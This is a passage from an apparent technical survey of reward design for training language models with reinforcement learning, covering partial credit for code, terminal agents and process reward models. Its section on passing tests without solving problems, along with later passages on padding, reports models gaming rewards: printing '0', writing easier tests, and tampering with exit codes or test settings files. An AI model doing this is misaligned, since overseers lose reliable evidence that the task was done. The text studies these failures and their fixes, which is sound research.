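Once an attempt succeeds, the size of the partial credit does matter. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) proposes a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the fraction passed for anything in between. Suppose four programs pass 0, 80, 80 and 100 percent of the tests. With a plain per-test reward, the two programs that pass 80 percent each have an advantage of +0.39, so GRPO would reinforce them along with the correct program. With the smaller partial credit,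 their advantage is −0.44, so GRPO would discourage them.

Tests also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that the plain share of tests passed is biased for this reason, and it gives each test its own weight. In a GRPO group, a test that every attempt passes adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out, so only tests that some attempts pass and others fail affect the update.

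### Programs for a robot-sorting factory

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that a model could not have seen. They built a set of programming tasks called DELTA and based part of it on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A part called a puller removes the first symbol and sends the robot along a route that depends on the symbol's colour, and a painter adds a symbol to the end of the tape. The game was graphical, so they invented a text language for the factories.

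In the HAS family of tasks, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as BRRR, a blue symbol followed by three reds. It has to track how much of the pattern it has just read. After BRR, another R completes the pattern. A B breaks the match but may begin a new one, so the factory should return to the state for one matched symbol instead of starting over.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with about four billion parameters. Before training, it failed all 128 attempts at every problem. One of its printed attempts rejects the robot at the first wrong colour, so it could find BRRR only at the start of a tape. It also leaves out the part names that the language requires.

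Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 742 problems with different patterns. At each training step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 problems. The researchers compared three ways of using the tests.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Full-pass throughout | No progress |
| Per-test throughout | Score levelled off after about 100 steps, with a full-pass rate below 0.01% |
| Per-test first, then full-pass | Full-pass rate below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

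Neither reward was enough alone. The full-pass reward had no successes to reinforce, while the per-test reward improved the programs without making them correct.

### Why the switch helped

Like the distance rewards for pushing a box, a per-test reward can score a policy that never fully succeeds above one that usually does. A policy whose programs always pass nine tests out of ten earns 0.9, while one whose programs pass every test 80 percent of the time and none otherwise averages 0.8. Under the full-pass reward, the first policy earns 0 and the second still averages 0.8. On the HAS tasks, simple factories may also have earned a large share of the per-test reward. If half of the test tapes lacked the pattern, a factory that rejected every robot would score 0.5.

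During the 450 steps after the switch, which look flat on a graph, the model wrote about 345,600 programs. Even a success rate of 0.01 percent would have produced about 35 correct ones. When one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each failure −0.26, so a rare success strongly affects the update.

Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the model discovering the key strategy. They call it grokking, a term for what happens when a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Their curve shows success on the training problems, so it resembles grokking mostly in shape. Compounding may also explain some of the suddenness, because each success makes further ones more likely, and a success rate that keeps multiplying looks flat until it reaches a few percent.

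Saving successful answers and adding up to three of them to later groups for the same problem shortened the wait before the rise, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the feedback.

A printed solution from the trained model handles the BRRR problem correctly. It returns to the right state after a broken match, and its rules work on tapes of any length. When the tape runs out, the robot circles between two pullers forever, which the game's rules count as a rejection. Most programmers would have sent the robot to the reject exit instead. The reward did not distinguish between the two kinds of rejection, so a designer who wanted factories that always stop would have had to test for stopping.

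### Problems where partial credit made less difference

Easier tasks could replace the per-test stage if they were closely related to the target. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate ones, and finally on HAS. The model reached near-complete success when the intermediate tasks involved matching repeated colour patterns, but not when they involved comparing binary numbers, although the two families were about equally difficult. A per-test reward doesn't require the designer to find a suitable related task.

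It failed on another family, PREPEND, where the factory has to put symbols such as BR at the front of the tape. The per-test score rose a little and levelled off, and the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Painters can add symbols only at the end, so the factory has to mark where the original tape ends, paint BR after the mark, and move every original symbol round to the back. A factory that only paints BR is right just for an empty tape or one that already consists of repeated BRs. Partial progress from that attempt towards a full solution probably earns little extra credit, which would explain why the reward helped so little.

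On ordinary programming problems, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that the per-test reward sped up early learning but did not improve final performance. By the end of training, models trained with it were slightly more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. In one comparison, the two rewards led to different outcomes on only 97 training problems, so partial credit did not systematically make new problems solvable. This fits the DELTA results if most of the problems were either already solvable or too hard for partial credit to help. A mixed collection may contain few problems like HAS, which the model couldn't solve but could approach in small steps.

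### Transfer to harder problems

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on different tasks, in which the model writes a program that predicts the position of an object bouncing inside a polygon. The untrained model could already solve a few of these tasks, so they used the full-pass reward from the start. The success rate on the training problems stayed flat for a long time, then jumped to about 70 percent near step 200.

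All the training problems came from the easiest difficulty level. On new problems at that level, the trained model's success rate was 70 to 85 percent, depending on the family. It was 50 to 75 percent one level up, 15 to 50 percent on medium problems and below 10 percent on hard ones, which have more complicated shapes and faster motion. The model also solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two features it had encountered separately, such as a moving container and gravity, up from almost none before training.

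The model still failed on specially constructed scenes where the motion repeats exactly. It had learned a simulation method that it could adapt and combine, but only within limits. Since this training had no per-test stage, the results don't show whether an algorithm learned through partial credit transfers equally well.

### Counting passed checks in terminal tasks

A model that works in a Linux terminal may need hundreds of commands to find a fault, repair it and prove that the repair works. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 15,000 such tasks, each with hidden checks. At the end of an attempt the model received

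r = P / 20

where P is the number of checks passed. The typical task has 4 checks and the largest about 35, so a complete solution earns 0.2 on the first and 1.75 on the second.

Yang and colleagues based the reward on the number of checks passed rather than the share because passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task usually takes more work than passing 2 of 4 on an easy one. Each check adds 0.05, including the last, so finishing a task earns no extra reward.

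After training on worked examples, the model solved 49.4 percent of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test set kept separate from the training tasks. Reinforcement learning with PPO raised this to 64.0 percent. That figure may be slightly too high, because it is the best score among versions of the model tested every ten training steps. The versions from steps 20 to 60 scored 55.1 to 57.3 percent, still well above the starting score.

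An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward improved only from 43.8 to 47.2 percent, but it also used different training tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison that changes only the reward, so the difference between 47.2 and 64.0 percent can't be attributed to partial scores.

With the same reward and training tasks, GRPO scored 51.7 percent at both steps 10 and 20, while PPO had reached 56.2 percent by step 10. The paper's explanation is that the attempts within many groups on hard tasks still had equal scores, and that repeating each task left room for fewer different tasks. PPO needed only one attempt per task because its critic supplied the comparison.

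Most of the improvement was on medium-difficulty tasks, where success rose from 58 to 78 percent. On hard tasks it rose from 30 to 33 percent. Hard tasks also offered partial credit, but it didn't produce a jump comparable to the one on HAS.

### Reward for almost the right sentence

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used a task where they could measure the starting probability directly. The model had to produce a 14-word film quotation exactly. The sparse reward was 1 if the quotation appeared, with a penalty for rambling. The graded reward used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's text into the quotation.

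With the sparse reward, the starting probability largely determined the result.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the edit-distance reward raised the final rate to nearly 50 percent. The sparse reward raised it from 0.48 to 10.0 percent, about a twentyfold improvement, though Clay and colleagues describe that training as a failure. Qwen2-7B's progress was also flat for about 40 steps before it learned the quotation. Longer training might have narrowed the gap between the two rewards for the smaller model.

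The edit-distance reward did worse than the sparse reward when the model was already likely to produce the quotation. Clay and colleagues trained another copy of the small model on the quotation beforehand, which raised its starting rate to 14.04 percent. Training with the sparse reward then raised the rate to 98.7 percent. The quotation has 68 characters, so if the edit-distance reward fell in proportion to the distance, one wrong character would lower it by less than 1.5 percent, giving the model little incentive to correct the last mistake. Switching to the exact-match reward once the quotation was likely, as in the DELTA experiment, might have solved this.

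The same study reports a large gain from rewarding reasoning steps on a single mathematics problem. A quotation task is a simpler test of partial credit. It involves no algorithm, but it shows that a sparse reward can work when the starting success rate is a few percent and stall when that rate is much lower.

### Addition that the model almost knows

A reward for the final answer alone can be enough when the model can already do most of the procedure. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) first taught a small language model to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out its working. On each line, the model copies the remaining digits, adds the last pair and the carry, and records the new digit. They then trained it on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

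Most of the procedure stayed the same. The mistakes were concentrated at a few tokens, where the model had to copy an extra digit but tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. Vassoyan and colleagues call these critical tokens. If the model got each of two critical tokens right 30 percent of the time and everything else was reliable, 9 percent of attempts would succeed, which is more than enough to learn from a sparse reward, whereas the abacus agent did not start with a mostly correct procedure.

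The final reward also depended indirectly on the important steps, because whenever the model got a critical token wrong, its answer was wrong too. The model therefore couldn't earn the reward by skipping the extra digit.

The main obstacle was the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier predictions. Designers often add it so that training doesn't damage what the model already knows, but here it also pulled the model back towards its old mistakes. Vassoyan and colleagues weakened the penalty wherever the original model had been unsure. The model, which had already learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, then learned eight-digit addition much better. Its probability of getting the critical tokens right stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty that probability often fell back to its starting value.

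Models that had practised with longer numbers began with higher accuracy but tended to stop improving sooner. Their remaining errors, such as miscopying a digit or repeating a token, were less regular. A final reward does little to correct such scattered mistakes, because it doesn't indicate which of the many tokens was wrong.

### Which reward should come first

The DELTA experiment moved from partial credit to the full-pass reward, much as AlphaCNOT's training moved from a distance-based reward to one for finished circuits. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite order. They trained agents to control simulated machines and find their way through mazes, first with a reward only at the goal and then with added rewards for getting closer. The added rewards were potential-based, so they didn't change the best policy.

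They tried switching about a twelfth, a sixth and a quarter of the way through training. The table shows the range of average scores across the three times. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.00 | 64.23 | 65.54–94.15 | 0.00 |
| Cart and pole | 0.14 | 3.88 | 3.18–14.61 | 0.38–1.55 |
| Lunar lander | 142.50 | 139.68 | 63.40–168.88 | 130.63–142.37 |
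| Cross-shaped maze, first goal | 64.94 | 67.32 | 75.19–81.90 | 60.57–63.96 |

The difference between the two orders is largest for the robot arm, but the agents didn't get equal amounts of dense reward. Agents that started with sparse reward had dense reward for at least three quarters of their training, while agents that started with dense reward had it for at most a quarter. The second group then switched to sparse reward, and the arm learned nothing from sparse reward alone. Their score of zero may mean that the switch came too early.

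A better comparison is with dense reward throughout, which gave the arm a score of 64.23. Starting with sparse reward raised the score to 94.15 when the sparse phase lasted for a quarter of the training, but the two earlier switches to dense reward gave scores of only about 65. Park and colleagues attribute the benefit to freer exploration at the beginning. Their maze agents tried more varied routes under sparse reward, while agents with dense reward headed more directly for the goal.

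The two recommendations address different problems. A robot arm that moves at random gathers varied experience even without a reward, and can learn from it once training switches to the dense reward. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero, so starting the HAS tasks with the full-pass reward would only have delayed learning. There is also less reason to end with a sparse reward in Park and colleagues' tasks, because the added rewards there are potential-based, whereas a per-test reward can keep favouring programs that are almost right.

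If the dense stage comes first, it should last until the learner sometimes succeeds completely. The DELTA model apparently reached that point when far fewer than 1 percent of its programs passed every test, but it was writing 768 programs per step. A robot that makes fewer attempts would need a higher success rate before switching to the sparse reward.

### Passing tests without solving the problem

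Partial credit can let a model earn reward without attempting the task. In one experiment, *Agnostics* (2025) trained a model to write programs in the programming language Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran normally but gave a wrong answer. The model began to write programs that ignored the problem, for instance by always printing "0", and often described them as drafts. Its reward from partial credit grew faster than its reward from full solutions, and it solved fewer problems than a model trained without partial credit.

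A model can earn a higher average reward by printing "0" than by trying to solve the problem. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem 10 percent of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and crashes or runs out of time the other 60 percent. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. GRPO would make this worse on hard problems. In a group that earns 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, the last attempt has an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had earned 1 for a full solution.

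A per-test reward would have given the same program credit only on tests whose correct answer was 0. The flaw in this case was rewarding programs for running, regardless of what they printed.

Models can also make the tests easier. In *MONA* (2025), a model first wrote tests and then wrote a program, which was rewarded for the share of those tests it passed, so writing easier tests could increase the model's reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to use both steps to collect reward without doing the task properly. The paper's method prevents this by training each step without passing back reward from the later one, so easy tests no longer increase the reward for the step that writes them.

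Other models interfere with the test program. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies two forms of this, one involving a process's exit code and the other a settings file for the testing tool. The paper reports an inspection of 200 cases of each form that an automatic rule had labelled as reward hacking. All 400 labels were correct, so the rule's rate of false alarms is probably below 1 percent. This figure doesn't measure how often models cheat.

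Partial credit would probably do little to prevent this kind of interference. Suppose three genuine attempts fail and a fourth makes the tests falsely report a full pass. If only a full pass is rewarded, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73. If the genuine attempts receive 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the tests they pass, the fourth's advantage falls only to +1.51, which is still the highest in the group.

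In the terminal tasks, the side effect of counting passed checks was longer attempts. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with a smaller model, attempts kept getting longer, since continuing might always pass one more check. In the main training run, the average number of turns doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. On Terminal-Bench, the trained model averaged 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning. Some of the extra work was useful, because the model solved more tasks, but on six unsolved ones it continued for 164 to 473 turns before running out of time.

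To prevent cheating, they had another language model screen the training tasks and reject those with leaked tests, shortcuts or checks too weak to confirm that the agent reached the goal. But the remaining checks run in an environment the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering while they run. Yang and colleagues suggest storing the tests where the agent can't change them and verifying that the files are intact before using their results.

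## Grading each step of mathematical reasoning

When a language model solves a word problem, a simple checker can compare the final number with the known answer. The steps leading to that number are much harder to judge because they are ordinary sentences, which a computer can't run as it could a program written by the model.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. Suppose a problem asks how much fuel a machine uses if it burns 2 litres an hour for 2 hours. Adding the two numbers gives 4, and so does multiplying them. Both solutions get the same outcome reward, although adding would give the wrong answer if the machine ran for 3 hours. A process reward can distinguish them if the designer has a reliable way to judge the step.

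### Training a model to grade steps

The usual judge is a process reward model, a second language model that reads the problem and the solution so far and estimates the probability that the steps are correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained an early one at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Human annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false step or one that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. After the researchers removed about a fifth of the data as unreliable, 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions remained.

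During training, the grader receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the human label. If the annotator called a step correct, the penalty is 0.11 for a grader that gave the step a 90 percent chance of being correct and 2.3 for one that gave it 10 percent. An outcome reward model learns the same way, but every step is labeled by whether its solution ended in the right answer, so nobody has to read the steps.

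Human labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several substitutes. One is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it succeeds. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such scores, which measure how promising a step is, from scores that measure whether it is correct. Counting successes would give 0 to a correct step in a problem the model can't finish, and could give a high score to a wrong step that the model usually corrects later. *LeanPRM* instead gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a grader for steps written in ordinary language.

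The abacus checker needed none of this, because it had a reference solution that specified the correct step in every situation. A process reward model has to predict whether a step is correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this makes it open to gaming in a way that a programmed check isn't. Small errors also add up, so a grader that accepts 95 percent of correct steps will accept all ten steps of a correct solution only about 60 percent of the time. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process reward models typically did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections. But a learned grader can accept a valid solution that nobody wrote down in advance, whereas the abacus checker ended the episode at the first departure from its reference solution.

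### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often its reasoning contained a mistake when the final answer was right. Human raters checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each system.

All the systems used the same 70-billion-parameter model. Some learned to imitate the human solutions in GSM8K. Others saw only five worked examples, then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned to imitate the ones with the correct final answer. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. The table gives both error rates in percent.

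| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
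| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With majority voting, the two training methods look almost equal if we count only final answers. Out of 1,000 problems, they would solve 765 and 777. But about 151 of the 765 solutions would contain a mistake, compared with 89 of the 777. That leaves about 614 and 688 sound solutions, a difference of 74 rather than 12.

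The outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, probably because recognizing a bad step is easier than predicting that it will lead to the right answer by luck. Uesato and colleagues warn that this effect may be specific to the dataset. In their experiments, it allowed training on the outcome reward model's scores to produce sound reasoning almost as often as the methods that used human solutions or step labels.

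The last two rows can't show which reward model was better for training. A difference of 0.4 points is less than one solution in 200, and the raters often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters saw would give 0.0 and 0.5 percent, while counting those that at least one rater saw would give 6.8 and 7.1 percent.

Their reinforcement learning also differed from PPO and GRPO. With the process reward model, the system generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. The system never added up the scores, so a solution couldn't score higher by having more steps.

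These error rates are no longer impressive. A model a tenth of the size, trained in 2026 on final answers, solved 92.3 percent of the GSM8K test problems with one attempt at each. The gap between right answers and right reasoning still matters because few later studies had people check the steps.

### Choosing an answer is different from training on a score

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to MATH problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Its pick was correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports this improvement as about 8 percent, which is the relative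 difference between the two figures.

Lightman and colleagues didn't test process rewards in reinforcement learning, though people often cite this result as evidence for them. The model that wrote the solutions never learned from the grader's scores. Suppose one solution in 100,000 contains nonsense that the grader rates very highly. A set of 1,860 samples would include such a solution only about 2 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning, each time the nonsense appeared, the update would make it more likely to appear again.

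OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* adds that nobody knew how far the result would apply outside mathematics. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues finds that process reward models often select answers better than outcome reward models do, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

### Why summed scores encourage padding

Because the return adds up all the rewards, longer solutions can earn more. If a grader gives each sound step 0.9, five steps earn 4.5 and ten earn 9.0, even if the extra five only restate earlier results. A reward of 1 for the right answer is too small to offset this. Nine sound but useless steps followed by a wrong one that scores 0.2 earn 8.3, while a correct five-step solution earns 5.5.

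Raising the reward for the right answer to 5 would fix this example, but the model could then add more steps. Making every score negative would encourage the model to guess immediately, like the agents that ended their episodes early to avoid penalties.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that models could get high process rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Training with learned graders that were good at selecting answers sometimes gave worse results than training with a plain reward for right answers.

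Their fix rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and the last step keeps its full score. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the rewards are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.9. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, because the later scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Repeating a step therefore adds nothing to the total.

Another fix, from *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025), replaces the sum with the minimum, so a step's value is the lowest score from that step to the end. The table compares the three rules for a grader that gives 0.9 to sound steps and 0.2 to wrong ones, with an extra 1 for a right answer.

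| Solution | Sum | Change in score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps, right answer | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The same steps, each written twice, right answer | 10.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Nine sound steps, then a wrong one, wrong answer | 8.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With either repair, padding adds no reward and the wrong solution gets the lowest total. Rewarding the change in score gives the wrong solution a total of 0.9 because that total depends on the first step's score. But the wrong step gets only 0.2, so training can still discourage it.

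Gao and colleagues combined their repair with a cap that gives no reward for scores above a threshold. With both and a reward for right answers, training improved all the models they tested, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues report that summing the scores made training collapse almost at once. Using the minimum score instead, models reached about the same accuracy as models trained with verified final answers, in 30 percent as many training steps. The best version trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also used verified answers for a tenth of its problems, averaged 53.3 percent on five benchmarks.

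Neither repair makes the grader more accurate, and taking the minimum has its own bias when the grader makes mistakes. If 5 percent of sound steps wrongly get a score of 0.2, a correct five-step solution has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one such step, and a correct ten-step solution has a 40 percent chance. This rewards the model for writing fewer and larger steps, which are harder to check.

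Rewards for the form of the reasoning can fail even more directly. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that subtracted 1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning, which was meant to stop the model from copying it there. The model learned to avoid writing the correct answer while it reasoned, and then guessed.

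### Why DeepSeek-R1 used the final answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. A set of rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format. In its technical report, DeepSeek says it had tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them.

A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. A solution can present the same calculation in one sentence or ten, which changes the number of rewards. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and people can't label at the scale required. Finally, a model trained against a learned grader will find ways to exploit it, and retraining the grader to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process.

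DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' result. But it concluded that the models' benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation. It published no scores from the attempts, so we can't tell whether the models failed badly or just helped too little.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without first seeing worked examples, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A starting rate of 15.6 percent is high enough for a sparse reward to work well, so the result is weaker evidence about problems where the model always fails. Nobody graded the steps the way Uesato and colleagues did.

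### Matching the steps of a known solution

In a small study, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO. A program, rather than a learned grader, compared the model's calculations with those in the reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also mixed this reward with an outcome reward in different proportions.

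| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The ten-point gap between process reward and outcome reward is too large to be explained by the choice of 1,319 test questions. Random variation in training could explain part of it, because Palandye and colleagues ran each version only once. The process reward also used the calculations in 7,473 human solutions, which the outcome reward did not use. A fairer comparison might have included a model trained only to imitate those solutions.

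Higher accuracy didn't come with better reasoning. On 45 selected questions, the reasoning was valid in 22 percent of cases with process reward alone and 40 percent with outcome reward alone. The process-reward solutions also often repeated steps and differed more from the reference in length, by 6.49 steps on average compared with 3.64. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that process reward produced more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length. The version with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did best, with valid reasoning in 60 percent of cases.

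These percentages correspond to only 10, 18 and 27 solutions. A third of the selected questions needed at least six steps, compared with 11 percent of the whole test set, so the process-reward model may have produced better reasoning on the easier questions that make up most of its score. Still, rewarding matching steps evidently didn't guarantee a coherent argument, because a solution could earn credit for each matching calculation and contradict itself in between.

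### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Since learned graders are unreliable, a designer might use them only where the final answer gives no guidance. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this with GRPO. If a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the final answers alone. If all eight are wrong, it uses scores from a process reward model. Groups with no right answer are common. After one pass through MATH with ordinary GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still gave no right answer on 39.9 percent of the problems.

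They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and tested them on six collections of problems. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy across the six, calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer, ordinary GRPO | 24.8% |
| Final answer, an improved version called Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
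| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the restriction | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The restriction made the largest difference. It raised the simple product's accuracy from 10.0 to 26.7 percent, only 1.1 points below VeriGate, which uses the scores in a more elaborate way.

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20 percent for the smaller model and 12 percent for the larger one. These are averages of relative gains, so tests with low scores count heavily. On AIME, the larger model went from solving two of 30 problems to solving three (6.67 to 10.00 percent), which counts as a 50 percent gain. In percentage points, the average gains over ordinary GRPO are 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. More than two thirds of the smaller model's total gain came from one of the six tests, and its lead over Dr. GRPO was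 only 1.2 points.

Their analysis of reward hacking shows that padding can be rewarded even when step scores aren't summed. Adding a step can't increase the product of the scores, because each score is at most 1. Yet high-scoring wrong answers tended to have more words and steps than low-scoring ones. The grader apparently overrated solutions that looked thorough, so changing how the scores were combined couldn't have solved the problem.

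Agrawal and colleagues also graded the models' solutions with a second process reward model that wasn't used to train them. On hard problems, the model trained on the product of scores averaged 0.508 with the grader used in training and 0.033 with the new one. VeriGate averaged 0.201 and 0.142. This is good evidence that VeriGate exploited its grader less. It's weaker evidence for their interpretation, that VeriGate reasoned better, because both models answered fewer than 2 percent of these problems correctly.

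VeriGate can wrongly favor the early steps of longer solutions, because it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose two wrong solutions have two and four steps, and every step scores 0.5. The steps of the short solution are then credited with 1.0 and 0.5, and those of the long one with 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Subtracting the average of these six values and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −0.16 and −1.09 for the short solution and +1.72, +0.78, −0.16 and −1.09 for the long one. Training would therefore encourage the first two steps of the long solution, although every step received the same score.

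Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all these sums, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages, but their proof doesn't cover differences in length. The bias probably did little harm here because the step scores stop counting once one attempt succeeds, but it would go uncorrected on problems the model never solves.

*RLVP* (2026) tested outcome and process rewards on an agent with 8 billion parameters that fixed almost none of the real software bugs it was given. The outcome reward didn't change the agent's behaviour. With the process reward, it made several times as many useful edits and test runs, but it still didn't fix the bugs.

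### A task where process rewards failed

Knowing the correct steps may not be enough either. For *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) built two sets of logic problems with known solutions. In one, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of 5 to 14 statements, such as that two burritos cost 12 dollars less than two crab cakes. Half of the problems had a missing link, so their correct answer was "Unknown". In the other set, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of rules.

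All three models trained with GRPO under an outcome reward learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, so their accuracy was exactly 50 percent, with 100 percent on the unanswerable problems and 0 percent on the answerable ones.

Liu and colleagues then tried many process rewards. They divided the reasoning by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and rewarded it separately from the answer or together with it. The scores came from another language model, from a program that compared intermediate values with the known ones, or from the model's own uncertainty. None of these rewards worked for any of the models on either set of problems.

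The comparison with known values is the closest of these to the abacus checker, so its failure is the most surprising. One possible reason is that giving up already earned reward. An agent that always answers "Unknown" is right half the time, while the untrained models solved less than 1 percent of the answerable price problems. Until the model could complete a whole chain, the reward for a few correct intermediate prices would have to outweigh the reward for giving up. The abacus agent had no such easy alternative. This explanation is untested, and Liu and colleagues give no scores or reward values for these attempts, so it is hard to tell whether different settings would have helped.

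Training the model on easier problems first did work, as did ANCHOR, which added a complete correct solution to each group of five attempts. If all five attempts earn 0 and the correct solution earns 1, the solution gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failed attempt gets −0.45, so the model learns to imitate the solution.

| Problems and model | GRPO | Easier problems first | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
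| Prices, Qwen-2.5-3B | 50.0% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| Prices, Qwen-3-0.6B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| Prices, Qwen-3-1.7B | 50.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Rules, Qwen-2.5-3B | 50.3% | 89.0% | 78.3% |
| Rules, Qwen-3-0.6B | 61.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Rules, Qwen-3-1.7B | 78.3% | 90.7% | 86.0% |

Starting with easier problems gave the better result in four of the six cases, but the outcome depended on how easy those problems were. The 3B model learned the price task after practising on problems with five dishes, but failed completely after practising on problems with eight.

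*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found process rewards useful on related tasks. Its reward combined the final answer with a score for matching a reference solution. On deductive problems, the gain was largest when the match score had a weight of 0.8. On problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, training on the final answer alone made the model worse, and giving the match score a weight of 0.2 was enough to fix this. Rewarding the answer as well as the steps may be part of why this training succeeded.

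### Is the final answer enough in theory?

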